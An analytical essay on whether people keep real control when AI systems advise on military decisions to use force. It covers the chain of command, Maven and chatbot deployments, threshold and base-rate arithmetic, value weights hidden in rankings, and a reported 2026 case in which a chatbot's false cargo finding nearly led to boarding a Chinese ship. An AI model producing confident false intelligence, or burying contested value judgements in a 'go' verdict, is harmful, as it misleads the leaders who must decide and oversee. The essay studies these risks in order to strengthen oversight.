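# Human authority over AI advice in the military decision to use force

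## What a Go/No-Go decision is and where AI enters it

In military use, a Go/No-Go decision is the decision to launch or withhold a use of force. The people who make it now have software that finds threats, drafts plans and ranks options, and the governments that buy the software say that people still decide. The term covers two decisions, and how far the governments' claim is true depends partly on which one they mean.

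A government makes a Go/No-Go decision when it chooses whether to begin or join an armed conflict. Scholars call this the resort to force and distinguish it from the conduct of a war once fighting has started. A commander also makes a Go/No-Go decision when choosing whether to launch an operation that the government has already authorised. In June 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of bad weather, then sent the invasion fleet after forecasters predicted a short break in it. He could have called off the landings, but not the war with Germany, which Britain had been fighting since 1939 and the United States since 1941.

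### From the analyst to the order

To see who advises and who decides, suppose a hostile neighbour has moved missile launchers up to the border. Procedures differ between countries, and the one below is roughly American.

An intelligence analyst sees the launchers first, in satellite images. The analyst counts them, compares the images with intercepted messages and the neighbour's past exercises, and writes an assessment that this is probably another exercise but possibly preparation for an attack. The assessment is advice, and the analyst has no say over whether anyone fires. But the analyst decides what goes into the assessment and how much doubt it conveys, and everyone further up works from it.

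The assessment goes to the staff, the officers who plan on a commander's behalf. They draw up alternative plans, called courses of action. In this case, these might range from moving air defences forward and waiting, to a cyber attack on the launchers' communications, to bombing the launchers. Under American planning doctrine, each course of action should be feasible and properly distinct from the others, so that the commander has a real choice. The staff also advises the commander by estimating what each would need, how many people it might kill and how the neighbour might respond, and usually by recommending one.

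The senior commander can accept, change or reject the staff's recommendation. In the United States, this commander heads a combatant command, a headquarters in charge of all American forces in a region or for a particular function. Commanders have standing permission to defend their own forces against attack, but in peacetime they can only recommend any other use of force.

The recommendation then reaches the defence minister and the head of government, who also hear from diplomats, intelligence chiefs and lawyers. Some leaders also need a legislature's consent. Germany's parliament, for example, must approve sending troops into armed operations abroad. At this point advice ends and the leaders decide whether to use force. They may take the commander's plan, ask for a different one, or conclude that the launchers do not justify a war. Human policy control here means their authority to decide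 whether force serves policy, to refuse it and to stop it.

If they approve, the defence minister sends down an order that names the objective and sets limits. The commander and staff turn it into instructions for particular units, with targets, times and rules about when they may fire. Shortly before launch, the commander checks whether the conditions still hold, and this is the Go/No-Go decision in Eisenhower's sense. If the launchers have moved next to a hospital, the commander may hold the aircraft back.

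Political leaders can also stop an operation at that late stage. In June 2019 President Donald Trump halted a planned strike on Iran. By his own account, he did so ten minutes before it was due, after he asked how many people would die and a general told him 150. An estimate from lower down the chain had helped turn a Go into a No-Go, so it matters a good deal who or what produces such estimates.

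### What the software does

An AI decision-support system is software that gives assessments, predictions or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. At the border, such a system might mark the launchers in the satellite images, estimate the probability of an attack, or rank the courses of action.

Commanders want this help because they have to combine a lot of information quickly, with lives at stake, according to a review of these systems by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, and finds that the second kind lacks accurate models and directly observed data. Software can therefore predict where a missile will land much more reliably than whether a neighbouring state intends to fire it. A government deciding on war needs to know both, but the neighbour's intentions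 usually matter more.

The older systems are mostly narrow. Computer vision, for example, picks out objects in an image. Many of the newer ones use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and the model composes an answer by repeating that prediction. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue from this that language models always make things up, and that the result sometimes matches reality. They worry that leaders will mistake fluent text for the product of truth-seeking or even ethical deliberation, and will defer to it.

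The mechanism does not settle how good the advice is. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, argues in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that the systems should be judged by what they can do, whatever they ultimately are. By that measure, they already do a large part of a staff's work. Smith points to their ability to retrieve and compare information, build scenarios and draft alternative courses of action, much faster and on a much larger scale than unaided people can. Smith also distinguishes judgement from intelligence, in the sense of reasoning from information, and leaves open whether machines might one day exercise judgement too.

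Governments usually answer such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, which means that no action follows unless a person approves it. Erskine and Miller, discussing nuclear weapons, say that people must take an active part in the decision and initiate the action themselves. The promise determines who gives the order, but a leader could keep it while relying on a machine for nearly all the reasoning behind the order.

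### Two routes to the resort to force

Erskine and Miller describe two general ways AI could come to shape a state's decision to fight. In one, software supports human deliberation by offering predictions or recommendations, perhaps displacing some of the people who used to supply them, but human leaders still make the final decision on whether and when to go to war.

The other is automated self-defence, in which a system has authority in advance to respond to an attack without a new human decision. Their examples are automatic responses to cyber attacks, and encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that escalate unintentionally. In the border case, a battery set to fire back at any launcher that fired could start a war before the head of government had heard of the attack. The human decision then comes earlier, when somebody chooses to switch the system on and sets the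 conditions under which it fires.

Erskine and Miller wrote in January 2026 that AI already contributed indirectly to decisions on the use of force, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse the information on which leaders rely. They also cited reports that contractors, including the consultancy Rhombus Power and a group of Silicon Valley firms working with American special forces, had tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. They called direct use in the war-room "imminent and inevitable" but also "speculative", and said developments so far were only nascent.

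The argument that AI will inevitably enter decisions on war rests on its spread through courts, hospitals and aviation, states' fear of falling behind their rivals, and technology companies' growing commercial interest in military work. These are good reasons to expect that somebody will offer such tools to heads of government, but weaker evidence that leaders will rely on them when deciding on war. If they do, outsiders may learn of it late because governments hold these discussions in secret.

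### What is in service in late 2026

The most prominent system now in use is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US defence department launched in 2017. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview about Katrina Manson's book on the project, says it began by using computer vision to search drone footage, because the military was filming more than its analysts could watch. In one example, five people watched a screen all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who led the project, wanted something larger, a digital map of the battlefield on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and aim at it.

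Maven more or less became that map. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that it combines drone video and satellite images with troop records and supply information. Manson reports that it has about 179 data feeds and that every American combatant command has the system.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary directed Pentagon and military leaders to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. That status normally gives a system a settled place in the budget. Vincent reports that on 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts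 to authorised personnel at every level of the units covered.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Stanley has a programme to promote, and his figure counts strikes rather than what they achieved. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson and once worked at the Pentagon, recalls that body counts misled the department in earlier wars. For the resort to force, the order of events matters more than the number, because Maven helped find and hit those targets after the government had chosen to fight.

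NATO (2026) announced in August that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June and had clearance to run on the alliance's classified network. The platform can work with various AI models, including those from Meta and the French company Mistral. In this year's Steadfast Deterrence exercise, it automated the opposing force's responses. That is closer to judging what an enemy might do than marking tanks in a photograph is, though an exercise enemy is much easier to predict than a real one.

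Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November, reports that all 32 member states have access, as does everyone in the command that runs NATO's operations. It describes the milestone reached this year as initial operating capability, which is a more modest label than NATO's own, though the two may refer to different things because NATO's is a technical one. Use has lagged behind access. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the roll-out, complains of a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of the alliance's headquarters, told Janes (2026) in March that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

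Individual allies are also buying Palantir's Maven system. Poland is the latest, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). Großwald's *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Poland signed the five-year contract on 27 November and that the defence minister put its cost at about $300 million.

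Chatbots have spread even more widely. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offered Google's Gemini before adding ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about three million staff are eligible to use the portal. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to a senior official. These numbers show how ordinary the tools have become, but we can infer little about war planning from them. The portal's military version of ChatGPT is for controlled unclassified information, which needs protection but is not secret, according to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). Plans for an attack would normally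 be secret.

Manson reports that American forces also used Anthropic's language model Claude alongside Maven in the Iran campaign. She says it sped up the steps leading to a quick decision but did not find the targets. She adds that American planners are beginning to try asking models whether a plan will work, for instance in deterring an attack on Taiwan, though she doubts they will rely on the answers yet. That question goes beyond locating a launcher and comes close to what a head of government would want to know before deciding on war.

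Public reporting shows analysts and commanders' staffs using AI, but it does not show a head of government consulting a model on whether to go to war. Heads of government, however, base their decisions on what analysts and staffs send them, and Smith argues in Military Strategy Magazine that AI can affect how people interpret their purposes and which alternatives they consider, as well as how fast they work. When AI does so much of the preparation, can its role in deciding whether to use force at all remain advisory, with accountable political leaders and their commanders still making that decision in substance as well as in form?

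## Whether to use force, and how, when and where

A government considering war must decide whether to use force at all, given the purpose of that force, the losses it would bring and the alternatives. Its armed forces must decide how, when and where to use it, and against which targets. Most military AI in service is used for this second set of decisions. Leaders who want AI only to advise on whether to use force need to be able to tell the two kinds of decision apart, but in practice the two often overlap.

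### What would count as a good answer

Suppose, in the earlier example of launchers on the border, that the head of government has ordered the air force to keep them from firing for a month. The staff can compare bombing the launchers with jamming their communications by estimating how many launchers each method would disable, how many aircraft it would risk and how many people live nearby. Some of the choices are morally grave, such as how much danger to civilians is acceptable. But the officers know what they are trying to achieve, so they can explain why one plan is better than another, and the results will later provide good evidence of who was right.

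The head of government has to choose the aim of using force. It might be to protect the border towns, discourage future threats, reassure an ally or bring down the neighbour's government, and a plan that suits one of these aims may ruin another. The leader also has to weigh the lives that a war would take on both sides, ask whether the law allows it, consider whether talks or stronger air defences would do instead, and think about what the two countries will be like afterwards. Equally well-informed people can disagree about all this because they care about different things. A good answer has to include reasons that a leader can defend in public, above all why the aim is worth the deaths and why nothing milder would work.

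In 2013, during Syria's civil war, the chairman of the Senate's armed services committee asked General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior American officer, to assess the options for using force. Dempsey (2013) described five, from training the opposition for about $500 million a year to securing Syria's chemical weapons for well over $1 billion a month. He described the forces needed for each option and its cost, likely effect and risks, but recommended none. He wrote that the decision to use force was "a political one that our Nation entrusts to its civilian leaders".

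*US Options in Syria*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Dempsey covered the costs and risks of intervening but not those of staying out. He told senators what a no-fly zone would cost, but not what might happen to Syria and its neighbours without one. They needed to know both to judge whether to use force.

### A threshold for acting

A short calculation shows why both sides matter. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, M the loss from ignoring a real threat, and F the loss from acting on a false one. If the government waits, its expected loss is p × M, the damage multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If it attacks, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Attacking is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

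p > F / (F + M)

Suppose software estimates a 0.7 probability of an attack from across the border. If the government thinks a mistaken strike (F) would be as bad as a missed attack (M), then F = M, the threshold for striking is 0.5, and the answer is go. If it thinks a mistaken strike would start a war nine times as bad as the attack it was meant to prevent, then F = 9M, the threshold is 0.9, and the answer is no-go. The satellite images and the probability are the same in both cases, so the answers differ only because the government weighs the two possible mistakes differently.

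People can set F and M themselves if a system reports p = 0.7, but a report of "go" in effect already has values for them built in. At p = 0.7, "go" follows only if F is less than about 2.3 times M. A developer may have fixed that ratio by choosing when the system should raise an alarm, or it may have emerged from training without anyone choosing it, and a leader who sees only the word "go" can't tell which.

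Real disputes about war are often about the values of M and F. In April 2026 the State Department's legal adviser defended that year's American attack on Iran in a statement reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), arguing that a state cannot have to wait until a declared enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because by then self-defence would be futile. This amounts to claiming that M is enormous. If M is 99 times F, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the answer would stay at go even after a large drop in p. Someone who fears that a mistaken attack would set off a long regional war will put F much higher. Better intelligence about Iran's programme might not bring the two closer to agreement.

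*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* argues that dividing the decision so that machines supply p and people supply the rest will not work.

The 2022 article on AI in military command predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will become steadily more blurred. It draws on the American strategist John Boyd, who held that people's experience and culture shape what they observe. Human judgement also shapes probability estimates. Before software can estimate the probability of a "threat", somebody has to decide whether that means an invasion or a raid, and whether it means this week or this decade. A different definition might change the estimate from 0.7 to 0.2. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict keeps more of the decision with people, though not all of it.

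### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts no loss from a justified attack, although people die in justified wars too. If that loss is C, the threshold becomes F / (F + M − C). With F = M and C at 60 per cent of M, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, and a probability of 0.7 no longer supports a strike. If C is as large as M, no probability supports one. For example, a government might be certain that its neighbour will seize an uninhabited islet and still be right not to fight over it.

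There are also options besides attacking and waiting. Suppose F and M are both 100 and p is 0.7, so the expected loss is 30 from attacking and 70 from waiting. Moving air defences forward might add a loss of 5 but stop four-fifths of the damage if an attack came. Its expected loss would be 5 + 0.7 × 20, or 19, which is lower than either. A system built to compare only attacking and waiting would recommend attacking and leave out the air defences. The calculation also rests on two unsafe assumptions: that a strike removes the threat, and that preparing one doesn't make the neighbour more likely to attack.

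Law and duty fit the formula even less well. The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and an attack that minimises expected loss may meet neither condition. A government may owe help to an ally under a treaty even when staying out would reduce expected loss. Many people would also say that it may not kill a thousand foreigners to save slightly more of its own citizens. F and M put all these lives on one scale, which is a moral position. The formula is useful for finding where values enter a recommendation, but it would be a poor way to decide on war.

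### A commander's whether and a president's how

One objection to the distinction between whether and how to use force is that it depends on where someone stands in the chain of command. When Eisenhower decided whether to launch the Normandy landings, he was deciding part of how the Allies would defeat Germany. Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, follows the chain from strategy through plans and rules of engagement to orders, and suggests that AI could help armed forces match their means to "given political and strategic objectives". Below the top of the chain, someone else has always set the objective, so a commander who decides whether to use force is deciding part of how to meet a president's objective.

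This is true, so whether a decision is about using force at all or about how, when and where to use it depends on whose decision it is. A commander who refuses to bomb launchers beside a hospital may save hundreds of lives, but the war goes on. The political leaders at the top of the chain of command can change the war's aim or end it, and human policy control concerns that power.

Nesting can also make the question of whether to use force seem to disappear. The State Department's legal adviser argued that the strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, continued an armed conflict that had been under way since June 2025 at the latest. The adviser said international law therefore did not require the United States to assess again whether force was necessary and proportionate, but that the strikes would pass those tests anyway. McBrien (2026) reports in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter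 on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* that Washington had already called its actions "necessary and proportionate" in a letter to the Security Council. A response on the law and policy site Just Security called the adviser's argument "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused".

Whoever is right about the law, President Trump had to choose whether to attack. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the decision at a briefing on 2 March, published as the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The military had spent 30 days moving forces into the region, partly to give the president "credible options". Trump's final order to attack reached Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, at 3:38 p.m. on 27 February, nearly ten hours before the attack. He could have refused until then, and the planners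 would have had to send the ships home.

A ceasefire collapsed after Iran attacked merchant ships, and the United States resumed strikes on 7 July. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that three days later, in a letter to Congress, Trump called the operations "defensive" and "limited" but reserved the right to take whatever further action he considered necessary to stop Iran from being a threat. That gives a commander little to measure a plan against. Software that ranks courses of action would have the same problem and would need a definition of success from another source.

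### Feasibility and the prospect of success

A second objection is that the decision whether to use force should depend partly on how it would be used. Dempsey told the Senate committee that it deserved advice on how force could work so that it could make that decision. If no plan can succeed, leaders should normally say no, so staff advice on feasibility can be enough for a No-Go, but a Go needs further reasons. Dempsey thought that all five of his options would probably help the opposition and put more pressure on Syria's government, but he warned that changing the military balance was not enough without careful thought about how to preserve a functioning state. Software that tests plans therefore has a good deal of influence, because leaders may never see a plan that it wrongly marks as unworkable.

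Philosophers and theologians have long treated feasibility as also a moral matter. One of the Just War tradition's moral conditions for fighting is a "reasonable prospect of success". Under this condition, a state should not begin a war it is unlikely to win, because the destruction would serve no purpose. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines the condition because it looks better suited to AI than most others. Applying it appears to require estimating a probability, which machines do well.

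Renic takes the case for machine forecasts seriously. Governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost, and some have fought out of revenge, fear or frustration. Experts misjudge wars too. In February 2022, Russian and Western analysts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Software might forecast better because it isn't swayed by grievances or the wish to please colleagues.

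His first doubt is about the data. A public ranking of 145 militaries can be based on their tanks and money, but morale, will and luck are hard to measure.

That is a fair point, but human forecasters cannot measure these things either, and a machine would only have to be more accurate than they are.

Renic makes a more fundamental argument about what success means. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the land that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Each has its own probability, but data cannot show which one Ukrainians should fight for. In Libya in 2011, Renic observes, NATO's military victory over the Gaddafi regime was never in doubt, and a good forecasting system would surely have predicted it. The country then collapsed politically, and slave markets eventually appeared on its coast. Leaders could therefore have drawn the wrong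 conclusion from a correct prediction of military victory.

Even when the aim is settled, a forecast of success does not show that a war is right. A large state has no right to conquer a small, peaceful neighbour, even if it is almost certain to succeed. A small state under invasion may be right to resist against heavy odds, and Renic notes that most writers on the subject allow for this when key values are at stake. He also worries that relying on forecasts could harm leaders' moral character, but the argument about success holds even if it does not.

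### The timetable of 1 August 1914

A third objection is that timing can force the choice. On 1 August 1914 Germany declared war on Russia, and Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered his army to mobilise. The army's only current war plan sent most of the troops west, to defeat France before turning on Russia. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a war in the east alone. Then the German ambassador in London suggested by telegram that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it.

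The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him this was impossible, because nobody could improvise the movement of a million men and their supplies. The Kaiser still held back the advance into Luxembourg for a few hours. Late that evening a message from King George V showed that the British offer had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

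Moltke may have been wrong, since Hermann von Staabs, a German general and railway specialist, argued after the war that the trains could have taken much of the army east. But the Kaiser had no second plan with which to challenge him, so an earlier decision about how to fight had largely settled whether to fight France. Whether and how to fight were still separate questions, as the Kaiser understood, but he raised the first one too late. Leaders who want a real choice in a crisis have to find out beforehand which plans their staffs have kept and which they have dropped.

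AI could widen or narrow a leader's choices. Software that could rework a railway timetable overnight might have given the Kaiser the alternative he wanted. A system that presents one finished plan, with a warning that the chance to use it is about to pass, would leave a modern leader with roughly as little choice as he had.

### Speed and merit in the Iran campaign

The campaign against Iran shows that fast execution can be very different from having a good reason for war. Caine said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that AI played a critical role in the campaign. Caine also credited months, and in some cases years, of planning against those targets.

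Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. According to DefenseScoop, he also promised that people would always make the final decision on which targets to hit, which to spare and when to fire. Those decisions concern how, when and where to use force. Cooper had no reason to discuss whether to fight, because the president had already decided that. But even if the military kept his promise for every missile, that would not show how the government reached the president's decision.

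The administration did make a case for the war itself. At the same Department of War briefing, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cited decades of Iranian attacks on Americans and said that Iran was building missiles and drones to shield its nuclear ambitions. He also said that the United States had repeatedly tried diplomacy while Tehran stalled. These points about the aim, the danger of waiting and the alternatives bear directly on whether to use force, and the speed of the first 1,000 strikes makes them no stronger or weaker.

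The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) lists four aims: to destroy Iran's missiles and the means of making them, destroy its navy, end its support for armed groups abroad, and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. The White House collected a month of officials' statements to show that these aims had never changed. Missiles, the navy and nuclear weapons recur throughout, but several of the lists leave out support for armed groups, and by 30 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio was including Iran's air force among the original objectives. By the end of March, Cooper was reporting that Iran's ships were not sailing and its aircraft were not flying.

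John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, considers the campaign a failure. Citing Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, he argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself, and that AI has made such bombing faster but not more successful. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each received just under three minutes' thought, and he blames this haste for errors such as the bombing of a school on the first day. The calculation is rough, since staffs can examine many targets at once and had prepared some of them long before. Most of his criticism concerns how the United States fought, so someone could accept all of it and still think that Iran's nuclear programme justified a different kind of war.

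Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026) comes closer to the question of whether to use force. It calls the operation a limited military success in the service of a strategic failure, because the government had not settled what political result it wanted. Early on, the killing of Iran's supreme leader and Trump's appeal to Iranians to take over their government suggested that the aim was regime change, which Vice President JD Vance soon described as incidental. The aims later included reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route that had been open when the war began. The administration rejects the charge of poor preparation, insisting in the White House's *CNN Is Lying to Undermine Operation Epic Fury’s Crushing Success* that the military had planned for a closure of the strait for decades. That may well be so, but planning for a closure is different from judging that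 the war was worth risking one.

Speed can still affect the decision to fight by lowering F, because a government that expects its forces to win quickly will expect a mistaken war to do less harm. If that belief lowers F from 9M to M, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.5. A probability of 0.7, previously too low to justify fighting, is then high enough, although the enemy has done nothing new. It is not publicly known whether faster targeting encouraged American leaders to expect a short war, but Trump spoke of four to five weeks the day after it began, according to Just Security. On 4 December, more than nine months later, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that ships in the strait were still being attacked and that Iran called its conditions for reopening it non-negotiable. Trump maintained that the American blockade of Iranian ports was working so well that he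 didn't need a deal.

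## How an AI recommendation is built before a commander sees it

Other people and their software do most of the work behind a recommendation before a president or a commander weighs the harm of a mistaken attack against the harm of a missed one. They collect data, fuse and label it, assess the threat, generate courses of action, score and rank them, and write the brief. At each step, somebody can unintentionally bias the decision on whether to use force.

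Assaad and Williams (2026) knew of no such system in direct use for decisions on war, so they imagined one in *Technology and tactics*. In their design, one set of AI models checks sensor data for departures from peacetime conditions, and another checks intelligence reports, news and transcripts for oddities. The results form a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a third set of models that suggests how to use force. The leader also has human advisers and is free to ignore the software.

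### Collecting and labelling the data

Collection gathers satellite images, intercepted messages, news reports and ships' position signals into a store of dated records. Somebody has to choose where to point the satellites, and agencies tend to watch the places they already worry about. In the earlier example of launchers on the border, ten satellite passes a day would catch every movement there. One pass a week over the neighbour's other borders might miss the same movements, which would make a nationwide exercise look like a threat to one country.

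The records also differ in age. Assaad and Williams point out that sensors and human sources report with different delays, so a system may combine reports from different moments into a picture of a situation that never existed. The image of the launchers may be an hour old and an intercepted order to load them a day old. The software would still count that order even if the neighbour had cancelled it overnight.

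Fusing means matching records about the same thing, so that a shape in an image, a radio signal and the name of a unit become one entry on a map. A label then gives the entry a meaning, such as "missile launcher, loaded, hostile". The word "hostile" matters most, because planning software will search for ways to attack hostile launchers and may pass over those marked "on exercise".

Many models learn to label data from examples that people have labelled by hand. Technology companies mostly send this work to countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, and Assaad and Williams doubt that workers can capture the nuances of a place they don't know. They cite Lavender, a system that Israel's military has used to identify targets in Gaza, as an example of a military relying on data labelled for civilian purposes. Training data collected in peacetime also includes plenty of exercises but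 hardly any invasions, so a model trained on it could miss a real attack as easily as raise a false alarm.

Even a correct label can get lost. In late February 2026 an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found two main failures. Somebody missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and the military's systems did not exchange data. That mistake concerned a target in a war already under way, but a lost note could also mislead a government deciding whether to start a war, for example if the note said that a neighbour holds the same military exercise every spring.

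### How often a flagged ship is guilty

Threat assessment turns the labelled records into a warning or a probability. A system that flags unusual things will mostly flag harmless ones. How seriously to take a warning depends on how rare the threat is and how good the system is.

Suppose that 1 ship in 1,000 passing through a strait carries parts for nuclear weapons. A system detects 95 per cent of these ships and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 ships, 100 carry parts, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 innocent ships. That makes 2,093 flagged ships, of which 95 are guilty, or about 4.5 per cent. In symbols:

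P(parts, given a flag) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

The 1 in 1,000 is the base rate, the share of all ships that carry parts. A commander who hears only that the system catches 95 per cent of smugglers may think that a flagged ship is 95 per cent likely to be smuggling. The actual probability is 4.5 per cent, which under the threshold formula would justify boarding only if missing a real shipment were more than 21 times as bad as boarding an innocent ship.

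If an informant had narrowed the search to a group of ships of which 1 in 10 carried parts, the probability that a flagged ship carried them would be about 84 per cent instead of 4.5 per cent. Without the informant, if a second system with the same error rates also flagged the ship, the probability would rise to about 69 per cent. That figure holds only if the two systems make their mistakes independently, and two systems that read the same false cargo list will probably both be wrong.

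These figures are invented, and a navy would struggle to replace them with real ones. Nobody knows how many ships carry weapons parts, and a chatbot's false alarm rate varies with the question and even its wording. The arithmetic is still a good reason to ask for more evidence before accepting a report of something very rare.

### Generating and scoring the options

To generate courses of action, a staff or its software needs the threat assessment, a list of available forces and an objective. If an officer asks a language model for three ways to neutralise the launchers, it will probably produce three ways to attack them and omit leaving them alone or calling the neighbour's president, because neither is a way to neutralise them. The model could write thirty plans as easily as three, and a commander might mistake thirty kinds of attack for a wide choice.

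Scoring then attaches numbers to the plans. Imagine 20 launchers and these estimates for the next month:

| Course of action | Launchers disabled | Deaths in the border towns |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb the launchers | 16 | 120 |
| Jam their communications | 10 | 80 |
| Move air defences forward | 0 | 40 |
| Do nothing new | 0 | 70 |

Bombing would cause so many deaths because the four surviving launchers would probably fire, while the neighbour may well be holding only an exercise. If the software ranks the plans by how many launchers they disable, bombing comes first. If it ranks them by deaths, moving air defences forward comes first and bombing comes last, behind doing nothing. Without the bottom row, a commander could not see that bombing was worse than doing nothing.

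Designers often combine several measures into one score, which requires deciding how much each counts relative to the others. If disabling one launcher counts as much as saving 3 lives, air defences still rank first. At 5 lives, jamming ranks first, and at 7, bombing does. As with the threshold for striking, a developer may have chosen the value of 7 without the cabinet's knowledge.

At that setting, bombing beats jamming by only two points, the equivalent of two deaths. No estimate of deaths in a possible war is nearly that precise, but a ranked list would still put bombing first and jamming second. The table also leaves out deaths on the neighbour's side and everything after the first month, so even a perfect ranking by either column would cover only part of what matters in deciding whether to use force.

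### Writing the brief

A brief condenses the assessment and the ranked options into a page or a few slides for a reader with little time. The writer, human or machine, has to drop most of the detail, and expressions of doubt are easy to drop. "Probably another exercise but possibly preparation for an attack" can become "possible preparation for an attack" in a summary and "attack preparations" in a slide title.

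Doubt also disappears when each step passes on only its most likely answer. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the launchers are real rather than decoys, a 0.8 probability that real ones are loaded, and a 0.8 probability that the crews of loaded ones mean to fire. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A brief that treats each likely answer as a fact would describe an attack as certain when the evidence makes it only slightly more likely than not.

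A language model can put all this into the standard format of an intelligence report, which readers associate with trained analysts and checked sources. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in the systems that support nuclear decisions may give leaders false confidence in their information, even if no machine can order a launch. A 2026 incident that did not involve nuclear command included a false claim presented in this format.

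### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

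*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which made the claim look more official but added no evidence. The report circulated within the military.

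Four anonymous sources told CNN that American forces began preparing to intercept the ship. According to the passages of CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Some retellings, including Ynet's, attribute both details to all four.

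Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the boarding and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is one person's guess about how China would have responded. In 1993 American officials insisted that the Yinhe, another Chinese ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and China protested but did not fight. American intelligence was badly wrong about that cargo without using a chatbot. Still, the 1993 search took place in port after weeks of negotiation. Sending armed troops to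 board a ship in the middle of a war would have been much riskier, and a commander's decision to do so could have left two governments deciding whether to fight each other.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Feng (2026) quoted Chinese analysts who called for the US and China to cooperate on AI safety in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

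Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to a "potential AI-hallucination". "Potential" is sensible because much about the AI's part remains unknown.

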